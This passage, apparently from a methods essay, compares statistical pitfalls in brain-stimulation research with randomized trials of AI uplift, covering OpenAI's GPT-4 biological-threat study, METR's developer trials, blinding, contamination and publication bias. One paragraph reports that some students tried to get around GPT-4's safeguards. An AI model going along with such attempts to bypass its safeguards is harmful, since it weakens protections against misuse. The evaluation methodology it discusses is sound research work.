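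The first analysis deserves more weight because AI could affect attendance after random assignment. If a helpful chatbot kept struggling novices coming back while struggling controls gave up, the people left in the AI group would be weaker on average than those left in the control group, and the second analysis would understate uplift. If frustration with bad advice drove people away, the second analysis could overstate uplift. There is little sign of either bias, since 13 people dropped out of the analysis in one group and 12 in the other, but similar numbers do not guarantee that the same kinds of people left.

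The researchers had planned both analyses. They treated the one that included every participant as the main one and reported its p-value in their abstract. A committee that did not know who had used AI decided who qualified for the other analysis. A team without those commitments could have reported only that AI significantly improved cell growing (p = 0.025) without stating anything false.

Two other choices affect this result. The researchers used preregistered one-sided tests because they were interested only in whether AI helps. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.10 and 0.05. They also made no correction for testing four individual tasks as secondary outcomes, arguing that each task reflects a separate skill. That argument is fair if a reader cares about growing cells in particular. But a reader looking for any task on which AI helped would need a threshold of 0.0125 to account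 for the four tests, and neither 0.059 nor 0.025 meets it.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The best-known dispute over multiple tests in uplift research concerns OpenAI's study of GPT-4, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students with GPT-4 used the standard version with its safeguards.

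Each person had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and scoring schemes. An expert scored the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader checked them again. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

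GPT-4 was associated with small gains in two of the five outcomes:

| Average gain, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Innovation, time and difficulty showed no clear change. OpenAI tested all five outcomes on all five tasks in both groups, a total of 50 comparisons, and applied a Bonferroni correction. Correcting for all 50 would require a p-value below 0.001. None of the differences was significant after the correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

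However, OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so had not adjusted for multiple tests. The footnote does not give a p-value or specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued soon afterwards that the correction was a mistake. He said researchers need it when they test many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis. In this study, the obvious question from the start was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and one test could answer it. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant), because an unnecessary correction had hidden a real effect, probably by accident. Walsh reported the same objection two months after the study appeared, writing that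 the results would have been significant without the correction. That claim is broader than the footnote, which covers only total accuracy.

Marcus is right that 50 equal tests did not suit the question. Scores for accuracy and completeness are probably correlated, as are one person's scores on different tasks. The Bonferroni correction counts each test as a separate chance of error, so it is too strict when tests are this correlated. Including outcomes that nobody expected GPT-4 to improve also made it harder to detect an improvement in accuracy.

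But the claim that accuracy alone was the obvious test would be more convincing if OpenAI had named accuracy as the primary outcome beforehand. OpenAI's account lists five outcomes without ranking them. A critic who picks accuracy after seeing that accuracy improved most among the experts is also using a researcher degree of freedom. Completeness or an average of the two would also have been a reasonable choice.

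Some of Marcus's other arguments have the same weakness. OpenAI had also counted how many people scored at least eight out of ten on each task, and among the experts the GPT-4 group did better on all five. Marcus compared this to five coin flips that all come up tails, which happens one time in 32. But coin flips are independent, whereas the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few more of the capable experts, it would have had an advantage every time. If scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the GPT-4 group would do better on all five one time in six even if the model were useless.

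Marcus also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. He described this as a fourfold increase, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. If GPT-4 made no difference and five experts were going to reach the threshold anyway, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time. He could also have quoted many other combinations of task, group and threshold.

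Given data like these, he was right to ask for a larger follow-up with experts and a single preregistered test. He was also right to object to reassuring headlines, since a nonsignificant result cannot by itself show that an effect is at most mild. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, and the p-value for that gain was just under 0.05 in OpenAI's one-sided test, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. Whether a gain of 1.9 points out of ten is mild depends on what it would mean in practice, which OpenAI acknowledged it did not know. OpenAI was more cautious in its discussion than in its headline, saying that access to the research version may help experts find information about biological threats.

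### How flexibility buries an effect

In brain stimulation research, positive results helped researchers publish, so they used their freedom in choosing outcomes and analyses mostly to find effects. An AI developer may prefer a small effect in a study about weapons and a large one in a study about office work, and the same freedom can help produce either.

Correcting for many outcomes can greatly reduce a study's power. With 25 people per group, as in each half of OpenAI's study, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has about a 54% chance of detecting a true effect of half a standard deviation. If that test is one of 50 and the threshold drops to 0.001, the chance falls to about 8%, and the observed effect must exceed 0.92 standard deviations, rather than 0.47, to be significant. A study that adds outcomes and corrects for all of them can therefore easily miss a real effect, even when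 each step looks like good statistical practice.

Selective reporting can also hide a real benefit. Suppose AI helps, and a study has a 54% chance of detecting the benefit on each of two independent outcomes. Both will be significant only 29% of the time. In the other 71%, a researcher who wants a null result can report only an outcome on which AI made no significant difference.

Decisions made before anyone collects data can have the same effect. The students in OpenAI's study gained less than the experts, but they used a version of GPT-4 that refused more often. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and some students spent a good deal of time trying to get around the model's safeguards. Their smaller gain might reflect their lack of knowledge or the model they used, and we can't tell which from this design. A very high threshold for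 success can also hide an effect. When OpenAI tried counting only scores of nine or ten, so few people qualified on most tasks that the comparison was useless. A threshold of seven gave much the same results as eight, which suggests that the choice between those two did not matter.

The problem would remain if researchers replaced formal tests with detailed observation, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. An observer who has watched people for days can still decide afterwards which behaviour was important, and readers have no error rate for judging that decision.

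Stricter significance thresholds can also be risky, because they make a trial more likely to miss a real effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research. For a trial with 80% power at the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05, the stricter threshold would cut power to about 50%, and restoring it would take about 70% more participants. That may be a sensible tradeoff in a study of office productivity, where a false positive wastes money. But OpenAI argued about its own study that when the question is whether a model could help someone build a weapon, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm.

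## Blinding, expectations and knowing which group one is in

Preregistering an outcome and an analysis stops researchers from picking a flattering result, but it does not control how participants behave. Knowing which treatment they are getting may change how people work, and that change becomes part of the measured effect. Blinding means keeping participants, assessors or analysts from knowing who received which treatment. Brain stimulation researchers try to blind participants with sham stimulation but often fail. In an AI uplift study, participants who use a chatbot know they are using it.

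### How well sham stimulation hides the treatment

Wallace, Cooper and colleagues (2016) report in *Perceived Comfort and Blinding Efficacy in Randomised Sham-Controlled Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* that people usually find tDCS least comfortable when the current comes on. A short burst of current should therefore feel like the start of a real session, and a participant who then feels nothing may assume that their skin has got used to the current.

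Most laboratories took this on trust. *The importance of individual beliefs in assessing treatment efficacy* (Fassi, Hochman and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which 84% of 173 studies used a sham similar to one that Gandiga and colleagues tested in 2006. That test involved 24 healthy volunteers and 23 stroke patients, mostly middle-aged or older, whereas many later experiments used students, who tend to feel more discomfort. Some experiments had no sham at all. *Transcranial direct current stimulation*, a critique of the field's methods, reports that only ten of 80 studies of how the most common protocol affects muscle twitches included a control condition.

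To test blinding, researchers usually ask participants at the end which treatment they think they received. Bang, Ni and Davis proposed a simple index in 2004, calculated separately for each group:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / number of people in the group.

People who answer "don't know" count only in the denominator. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, about 0 if people guess at random, and −1 if everyone guesses incorrectly.

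In *Rethinking Clinical Trials of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (2012), O'Connell, Cossar and colleagues recruited 100 people who had never had tDCS and told them the study was about word memory, so they would not focus on detecting the sham. Each person had two sessions at least two weeks apart. One session gave 20 minutes of real stimulation at 2 milliamperes, and in the other the experimenter secretly switched off the current after 30 seconds. After a memory test, participants said whether they thought the stimulation had been real.

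*Blinding is compromised for transcranial direct current stimulation at 1 mA* (Turi, Csifcsák and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a weaker current would solve the problem, as many researchers had assumed. The study included 192 young adults in three cities. Half received 1 milliampere for 20 minutes, and half received a sham with 15 seconds at full strength. Each participant received only one of the two, so they could not compare the sensations.

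| | Received | Guessed real | Guessed sham | Undecided | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Connell and colleagues, first session | Real | 39 | 15 | not offered | 0.44 |
| | Sham | 20 | 25 | not offered | 0.11 |
| O’Connell and colleagues, second session | Real | 39 | 5 | not offered | 0.77 |
| | Sham | 6 | 46 | not offered | 0.77 |
| Turi and colleagues | Real | 52 | 20 | 24 | 0.33 |
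| | Sham | 38 | 32 | 26 | −0.06 |

At 2 milliamperes, blinding was poor in the first session and had almost completely failed by the second, when participants could compare two experiences. This is a serious problem for the many tDCS experiments that test each person with both real and sham stimulation. Blinding failed less badly at 1 milliampere. Slightly more of the sham group guessed wrongly than correctly, but 54% of the real group thought their stimulation was real, compared with 40% of the sham group. The evidence for this difference is only moderately strong, and Turi and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis.

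The difference between the groups' beliefs determines how much bias expectations can cause. Suppose that believing one has received real stimulation raises a memory score by 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the current does. The bias is then

difference in belief × effect of belief.

In O'Connell and colleagues' first session, 72% of the real group and 44% of the sham group believed they had received real stimulation, so the bias would be 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.08 standard deviations. In the second session the gap was 77 percentage points, so the bias would be 0.77 × 0.3 = 0.23, which is most of the 0.29 that Horvath and colleagues estimated for accuracy on n-back tasks.

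Assessors can also work out which treatment a participant received. In O'Connell and colleagues' study, the assessor noticed red skin near an electrode after 59 of the 98 real sessions but only one of the 96 sham sessions, so a red mark made it almost certain that the current had been real.

Other results at 2 milliamperes are more reassuring. *Age as a Mediator of tDCS Effects on Pain*, a meta-analysis, cites several trials in which participants guessed their group no better than chance, and suggests that blinding works for older people. That may be true, since older people feel less discomfort. But a small trial can easily miss a failure of blinding. A trial with 20 people per group would have only about a 43% chance of detecting a difference in belief as large as the one in O'Connell and colleagues' first session.

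Asking participants to guess their group at the end of a study may also be too late, because someone who noticed the current stop during a task might have forgotten by then. Greinacher, Buhôt and colleagues (2019), in *The time course of ineffective sham‐blinding*, gave 32 adults ten minutes of real stimulation in one session and 20 seconds of sham stimulation in another, both at 1 milliampere. The two sessions felt different for five minutes after the sham current had stopped, according to a summary by Turner, Jackson and Learmonth (2020), in *Is the “end‐of‐study guess” a valid measure of sham blinding*. In their follow-up at 2 milliamperes, Turner and colleagues asked participants every 30 seconds whether the stimulation was on and how sure they were.

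### Whether belief matters more than the current

Fassi and colleagues went further and examined whether participants' beliefs predicted their results better than the treatment they had actually received. They reanalysed four datasets with 387 participants in total:

| Participants | Treatment | When researchers asked about belief | What predicted the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 patients with treatment-resistant depression | TMS | At the end | Belief; actual treatment added nothing significant |
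| 52 older patients with depression | Deep TMS | After the first week | A combination of belief and actual treatment |
| 64 adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | tDCS at home | At the end | Both, separately |
| 150 healthy adults | tDCS at several strengths | At the end | Belief; actual treatment added nothing significant |

In the first dataset, depression scores over six weeks fell 6.7 points more among patients who believed their treatment was real than among those who believed it was sham. The difference is large, but it doesn't show that belief caused the improvement, because patients who feel better have good reason to conclude that they are getting the real treatment.

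A hypothetical trial shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 50 of 100 patients recover, and neither the treatment nor their beliefs about it affect recovery. At the end, 70% of the recovered patients guess that they had the real treatment, as do 30% of the others. Of the 50 patients who guess "real", 35 have recovered, compared with 15 of the 50 who guess "sham", so belief strongly predicts recovery even though it didn't cause it.

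Fassi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation for the first and fourth datasets. The second dataset is more useful because researchers asked about belief before the differences in depression appeared. In it, the patients who improved most had received real TMS but believed it was sham, which is the opposite of what a simple placebo effect would produce. With 52 patients divided among four combinations of belief and treatment, this pattern could easily be a fluke.

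The fourth dataset is also weak evidence that belief matters more than the current. Belief improved the statistical model with a p-value of 0.045, while the p-value for actual treatment was 0.093. These values fall on opposite sides of 0.05 but are too similar to show that one predictor is better.

The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' objections with the paper. One reviewer pointed out that actual treatment still mattered in the second and third datasets, so the claim that belief explained outcomes better did not hold across all four. Another thought the findings were consistently overinterpreted. In response, Fassi and colleagues removed "consistently" from the abstract and limited the claim to some cases. They also added an example of a stimulation study in which the actual treatment explained results that belief could not. The revised paper reasonably concludes that researchers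 should record participants' beliefs, preferably before outcomes change, because a comparison of real and sham groups may partly measure the effects of those beliefs.

### Why a chatbot has no convincing sham

Participants in an uplift study know whether they have AI because they read its answers and decide what to ask next, whereas tDCS participants have to infer their treatment from a tingle. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers often find blinding infeasible for this reason. The difference in belief in the formula above is therefore close to 1, so the estimate of uplift includes the whole effect of knowing that one has AI.

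For the control group, an older or weaker model makes a better sham than a fake assistant that returns search results in a chat window. The fake might convince people for a few minutes, but over several days most would notice that it could not follow a conversation. If everyone knows they have an AI assistant but not which model it is, researchers can blind the comparison between models. Such a trial measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, but not how much either adds to internet search.

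Knowing one's group can affect an uplift study through expectations, effort, use of AI by the control group, and decisions about taking part. Researchers need to measure each one separately because they can push the result in different directions.

### Expecting AI to help

An expectancy effect is a change in performance caused by what participants believe about their treatment. Human-computer interaction researchers have studied it by telling people that an AI system is helping them when there is none.

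*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human–Computer Interaction* (Kosch et al.) reports two experiments of this kind, with 369 and 100 participants. People solved word puzzles, sometimes falsely believing that an AI system was adapting the interface to help them. They expected to do better with the system, and still thought so afterwards. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this is weak evidence that expectations improved performance, because people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect a high score.

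In a 2024 study, Kloft and colleagues told participants that an AI system would either improve or worsen their performance on a letter-recognition task. Again there was no AI. Participants expected to do well whichever description they heard, which shows that researchers can't remove high expectations simply by describing an AI system negatively. On average, participants did somewhat better when they thought the system was active. A statistical model of their responses suggested that they were gathering more information before answering, which is a plausible mechanism for the improvement.

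Villa and colleagues used a sham that more closely resembled brain stimulation. They told participants that a brain-computer interface was playing inaudible sounds to improve their thinking, though it played nothing. Participants still believed afterwards that it had helped, and those with higher expectations took more risks in a card game.

These tasks were short and simple. Novices who expect to succeed may persist longer in a laboratory, but they won't learn missing facts about DNA by being optimistic. The effects of expectations could therefore be much smaller in long technical tasks, or larger if most people mainly lack persistence.

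Researchers can measure expectations by asking all participants how much they think AI would help, before random assignment and again during the study. In the Active Site trial, the two groups initially rated AI's usefulness similarly, at 4.0 out of 5 in the control group and 3.8 in the AI group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Any boost from high expectations may therefore have faded during the trial.

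### Developers who thought they were faster

The clearest case of participants misjudging AI's effect is a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025). The trial's 16 software developers had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

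When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, about two hours on average.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
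| Developers' forecast before the trial | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, but the measured figure was 119%, so the tasks took about one and a half times as long as their estimate implied. The true slowdown could have been very small, since the interval almost reaches zero, but the interval clearly excludes the 20% saving they thought they had made.

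An uplift study therefore cannot rely on asking people how much AI helped them. Many stimulation trials depend on patients' own ratings of pain or mood, which can't be measured directly. Developers' working time is easier to check. If METR had relied on developers' own estimates instead of timing their work, it would have reported a substantial benefit.

The trial also shows that high expectations do not guarantee better performance. They may have encouraged developers to keep using AI on tasks they could have finished faster alone. But the trial cannot isolate the effect of expectations, because nobody used the same tools while expecting them to be useless. It also covered only 16 developers who knew their code very well, using tools from early 2025, so it does not measure how newer tools affect these developers or how AI affects beginners.

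### Unequal effort

People assigned to work without AI may feel that they have lost out and give up sooner, which exaggerates uplift. Or they may work harder to prove that they don't need AI, which makes uplift look smaller. Those with AI may relax because they expect it to do the work, or put in extra hours because the tool is interesting.

Active Site asked participants to rate their workload on each task they had worked on that day. Averaged by week, the ratings were fairly similar in the two groups:

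| | Internet only, week 1 | AI, week 1 | Internet only, week 8 | AI, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Performance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The trial paper describes all three ratings as similar, which is fair for effort, where the gap in the last week was about 0.15 standard deviations. But the groups' ratings of their own performance differed by about half a standard deviation in the first week, which is harder to dismiss. Self-rated effort is also an imperfect measure, because someone who struggles for an hour without AI may report more effort than someone who works steadily for three hours with it.

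Researchers can check the ratings against records of behaviour, such as attendance, time spent working and number of attempts, and decide in advance how large a difference between groups would worry them. Active Site's participants attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, so there was little room for large differences in attendance.

To limit the problem, researchers can pay both groups equally and promise the control group access to the AI system afterwards. An hourly rate, like METR's, gives people no financial reason to finish quickly. A bonus for success gives everyone a reason to persist, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues point out.

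### Contamination

Contamination occurs when members of the control group use the AI system or one like it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating than in drug trials, because control patients usually cannot get an experimental drug, but anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. A related problem is spillover, in which participants with AI pass on what they have learned to people without it.

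Both usually make uplift look smaller. Suppose a share *a* of the AI group and a share *c* of the control group actually use AI, and AI helps every user by the same amount. Then

observed difference = (*a* − *c*) × true effect of using AI.

If everyone in the AI group uses AI but 30% of the controls do too, a true effect of 20 percentage points appears as 14. Researchers can estimate the effect of use by dividing the observed difference by the gap between the two groups' rates of AI use, which here is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. That calculation fails if AI helps controls who break the rules more than it helps other participants, or if being assigned to the AI group affects people who never open the chatbot.

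Active Site enforced its ban on AI tools with firewalls on the study's laptops and network. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and staff blocked email and messaging. Active Site also barred participants from studying the tasks at home, where the firewalls could not stop them from using AI.

The researchers asked people in the control group, when they finished or left the study, whether they had used AI. Of the 76 people, 65 said never, two said once and two said occasionally (in up to a quarter of sessions). The other seven didn't answer. Excluding the four who admitted using AI did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

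According to the formula, more contamination would still have made little difference. Two of the 77 people in the AI group left within 48 hours without using the tools, so *a* was about 0.97. If all seven people who did not answer had also used AI, *c* would have been 11/76, or 0.14. The upper limit of the interval for the difference in success on the core tasks was 6.9 percentage points in favor of AI. Dividing by *a* − *c*, or 0.83, raises that limit to 8.3 points. Much more widespread cheating could have hidden a larger effect, but there is no sign of it in the survey.

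People may deny breaking a rule, especially if they fear losing their pay. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Others would rather offer incentives for following the rules than rely on detection alone. Amnesties should cover both groups, because people in the AI group may also have used banned tools.

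Removing everyone who cheated only partly solves the problem, because the controls who turn to AI may be the ones who are struggling most. The remaining controls would then be stronger on average than the AI group. The main analysis should still keep everyone in their assigned group, with the adjusted estimate reported beside it.

### Who agrees to work without AI

People may refuse to join a medical trial because they don't want the placebo. AI researchers now have a similar problem, because many people don't want to give up their usual AI tools. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, as any randomized trial must, so its results come only from people who were willing to spend eight weeks without AI if assigned to.

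METR had this problem when it tried to update its developer study. In August 2025 it began a larger trial with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

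Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR warned that selection had made the estimates unreliable. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who was interested. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

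Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens only after developers have submitted their tasks. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. The average saving is 25%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps, those tasks are only a third of the ones submitted, and the average saving in the trial falls to about 17%. The trial still makes a fair comparison for the submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

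METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its new data gave only weak evidence of how much. The first conclusion is plausible, since the people and tasks with most to gain were the most likely to be missing. But those missing could also have included people who disliked AI, or tasks that developers found tedious for other reasons, so nobody can correct the 4% or 18% estimate from these data alone.

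Researchers can measure selection by recording everyone they invite and asking those who decline why. They can also ask participants to describe the tasks they are holding back and estimate how much AI would help with each. Drawing tasks at random from a project's existing list is a better safeguard, because developers then cannot choose which to submit. Higher pay may persuade more people to accept work without AI, though at some point they will refuse any reasonable rate.

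People can also leave after assignment. Active Site's main analysis counted the tasks they had not completed as failures, so part of any measured difference between groups may come from differences in willingness to stay.

### Blinding the people who score and analyse

Researchers can still stop their own expectations from affecting the scores, and Active Site's procedure is a good model. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups and uploaded the assignments directly to a database that hid them from staff. Each participant received a secret code for submitting samples and a separate pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for everyday use in the laboratory.

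Two coordinators knew who was in each group. They collected the samples but took no part in designing the study, judging the results or analysing the data. Before assessment, staff mixed samples from the two groups and processed them in batches, so that an assessor couldn't guess the group from when a sample arrived. The team finished its analysis plan and code before learning which group was which.

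This works especially well because an assessor cannot tell from a sample of cells whether the participant used a chatbot. Written plans are harder to assess blind, because an assessor may recognise an AI system's vocabulary or formatting and score the answer more generously or more harshly as a result. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, the blinded expert might have been able to tell from the style of some answers which ones came from people with the model. Red skin gave the assessor in O'Connell and colleagues' study a similar clue.

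Researchers can test for this by asking scorers to guess the source of each answer and calculating the blinding index. If the scorers can identify the source, someone outside the scoring team could rewrite all the answers in a standard format. The rewrite must not correct mistakes or remove useful detail, so a second person should check a sample against the originals.

Blinding assessors and analysts protects the measurement from their expectations, but participants' expectations can still change how they behave. If participants with AI persist for longer because they expect to succeed, a blinded assessor will correctly record that more of them succeeded.

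### Whether expectation belongs in the estimate

Some researchers treat participants' expectations as a bias to remove, and others treat them as part of using AI. Paskov and colleagues describe this as the main choice in interpreting studies of AI uplift. The choice depends on whether the study is about the model or about people who have access to it.

Researchers comparing two models want to know how much each model's answers contribute to participants' performance. If participants try harder with the newer model because they have read that it is better, the measured difference will include the effect of its reputation. Expectations also change with the news and with experience, as they did during Active Site's eight-week study, so an estimate that includes them may not apply a year later. Expectation is therefore a bias in this kind of comparison, and researchers should hide which model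 each participant has.

A government deciding whether the public should have access to a model needs to know the total effect of access, including any effect of people knowing that they are using the model, since they will know this after release. If confidence makes them persist until they succeed, their success is a consequence of access, even if the model's advice was no better than a search engine's. A study that removed that effect would understate what happens after release. The same applies to an employer who wants to know whether giving staff an AI system will save time.

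This argument holds only if participants' expectations resemble those of the people the decision concerns, and a paid student may be much more or less confident than someone planning an attack. Ordinary use also doesn't involve knowing that one is in an experiment. A control participant who gives up because others received a better tool makes uplift look larger than it is, and nobody outside the trial will be in that position. Researchers who want to measure the effect of real access should therefore include the confidence people get from having AI, but try to prevent control participants from being disappointed that they were denied it.

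Expecting AI to help can also make people more likely to attempt a task. Most uplift studies miss this effect because they pay everyone to attempt the task and measure only how often they succeed. Suppose that 100 people would attempt something dangerous without AI and 5% would succeed. If access to AI makes another 100 people confident enough to try, and the success rate stays at 5%, the expected number of successes doubles from five to ten. A trial with paid volunteers would still find a risk ratio of 1.

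## Unpublished results and partial reports

A careful trial can still mislead people who never hear of similar trials that came out differently. Publication bias occurs when a study's results affect whether researchers publish it. Suppose 40 laboratories test a treatment that has no effect, using the usual two-sided test. On average, one finds a significant benefit, one finds a significant harm and 38 find no significant effect. If only the laboratory that found a benefit publishes, readers see one positive study and cannot discover the problem by reading it closely.

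Missing studies bias the published average only when results influence what gets published. If a laboratory closes before it can write up a study, the average becomes less precise but not biased, because the missing result was as likely to be high as low.

### Two tests for missing studies

Reviewers who combine studies often start with a funnel plot, a graph with one dot per study. The horizontal axis shows the estimated effect and the vertical axis shows its precision. Precise studies cluster near the top, close to the true effect, while small studies scatter widely at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one bottom corner is empty.

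A method called trim-and-fill uses the empty corner to correct the average. Suppose reviewers find five experiments:

| Estimated effect | Standard error | Mirror image added by trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | −0.3 |

Weighting each experiment by one over its squared standard error gives an average effect of 0.27. The two least precise experiments have the largest effects, and no similarly imprecise experiments have correspondingly small ones. The method removes these two, which lowers the average to 0.20. It then restores them and adds two invented experiments with effects as far below 0.20 as the restored ones are above it, so the average of all seven is also 0.20.

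This correction assumes that the missing studies mirror the published ones. But small studies can have larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as more intensive treatment. With only five studies, the lopsided pattern could also be due to chance.

Trim-and-fill works worst when publication depends on statistical significance. Suppose a treatment has no effect, every experiment has 20 people per group, and only significant benefits are published. The published estimates then average 0.74, and none is below about 0.62. Trim-and-fill balances the estimates around a point within their own range, so its corrected average can't fall below about 0.62 either. *No evidential value in samples of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) studies* (Medina and Cason, 2017) cites simulations in which the method reported an effect of about 0.7 when the true effect was zero.

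Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, who ran the Beatles experiment, devised an alternative called the p-curve. It uses only significant results, so unpublished null results cannot affect it. If there is no true effect, all p-values are equally likely, including those below 0.05. If there is a true effect, very small p-values are more common than those just under 0.05.

| Power of the studies | Share of significant p-values below 0.01 | Share between 0.04 and 0.05 |
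|---|---|---|
| 5% (no effect) | 20% | 20% |
| 33% | 42% | 10% |
| 80% | 74% | 3% |

To test whether a set of results differs from the flat pattern in the first row, reviewers divide each p-value by 0.05. Four results of 0.01 each become 0.2. The lowest 20% of a standard normal distribution lies below −0.84, so the combined score is

4 × (−0.84) / √4 = −1.68,

which gives a p-value of 0.046. These four studies therefore provide some evidence of a real effect. Results of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 cancel out, giving a score of 0 and a p-value of 0.5. A second test checks whether the curve is flatter than it should be if the studies had 33% power. Four results of 0.04 would be significantly flatter (p = 0.006).

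The p-curve has its own weaknesses. Reviewers have to choose one p-value to represent each study, but many papers report several or give no exact figure. Researchers who try analyses until one is significant tend to stop just under 0.05, which can flatten the curve even if the effect is real. The method also assumes that significant results are equally likely to be published, however small their p-values are.

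### What the p-curve showed for tDCS

Medina and Cason applied the p-curve to two sets of tDCS studies in healthy people. For the first, they searched PubMed in 2014, narrowed 569 papers to the 223 that measured some aspect of cognition, and put these in random order. They had to read 58 papers to find 30 with a usable p-value, because the other 28 reported no suitable test of their own hypothesis.

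The second set came from the meta-analysis of working memory by Mancuso and colleagues. Of its 34 experiments, 22 had a usable significant result. Both sets included papers that reported more than one suitable result, so Medina and Cason repeated the analysis with the alternative results. For the cognition studies, they also drew 10,001 random combinations of results and analysed the one with the median average p-value.

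| Studies and results used | Test for a real effect (p) | Test for power below 33% (p) | Estimated power (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 on cognition, main results | 0.24 | 0.02 | 8% (5% to 27%) |
| 30 on cognition, alternative results | 0.06 | 0.11 | 16% (5% to 40%) |
| 30 on cognition, median combination | 0.08 | 0.08 | 14% (5% to 37%) |
| 22 on working memory, main results | 0.47 | 0.01 | 5% (5% to 22%) |
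| 22 on working memory, alternative results | 0.55 | 0.009 | 5% (5% to 20%) |

None of the five analyses found evidence of a real effect. The analysis of 30 studies had about a 93% chance of finding such evidence if the studies had 33% power, and an 80% chance if ten of the studies had a large effect of 0.8 and the other 20 had none.

Even so, the results for cognition do not show that tDCS did nothing. The estimated power of 14% is close to the 15% power of an experiment with 20 people per group and a true effect of 0.3. At that power, about ten of 30 significant p-values should be below 0.01, compared with six if there is no effect, and 30 studies are too few to distinguish those patterns reliably. A modest effect studied with very small samples could therefore produce much the same curve as no effect. Medina and Cason accept that some of the studies may have found real effects.

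The results for working memory are worse, because an estimated power of 5% is what random data would produce. Medina and Cason also found that only five of the 23 studies comparing anodal stimulation of the left prefrontal cortex with sham had a significant overall difference. Yet 20 reported some significant effect that supported their hypothesis, usually one that depended on another factor, such as the type of item or test. In a design with three factors of two levels each and three outcomes, researchers can run 21 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 66%.

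The p-curve doesn't directly contradict the small benefit that Mancuso and colleagues found when people practised memory tasks with stimulation. They pooled the overall differences between real and sham stimulation, most of which were not significant, whereas Medina and Cason tested the significant results that the papers emphasised. Those results were more complicated claims, and the p-curve gives good reason to distrust them. The study with the smallest p-value in either set, 0.0001, had already failed to replicate (p = 0.97).

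### Meta-analyses that others could not reproduce

A meta-analysis can also be hard to check. In *A Methodological Evaluation of Meta-Analyses in tDCS*, Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues (2024) went back to the original papers and tried to recalculate the results of three meta-analyses of tDCS and motor learning, two on recovery after stroke and one on trainee surgeons.

| | Stroke (2016) | Stroke, cathodal current only (2018) | Trainee surgeons (2021) |
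|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects in the meta-analysis | 21 | 20 | 6 |
| With enough information to attempt a recalculation | 17 | 18 | 2 |
| Matched to two decimal places | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Matched to within 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
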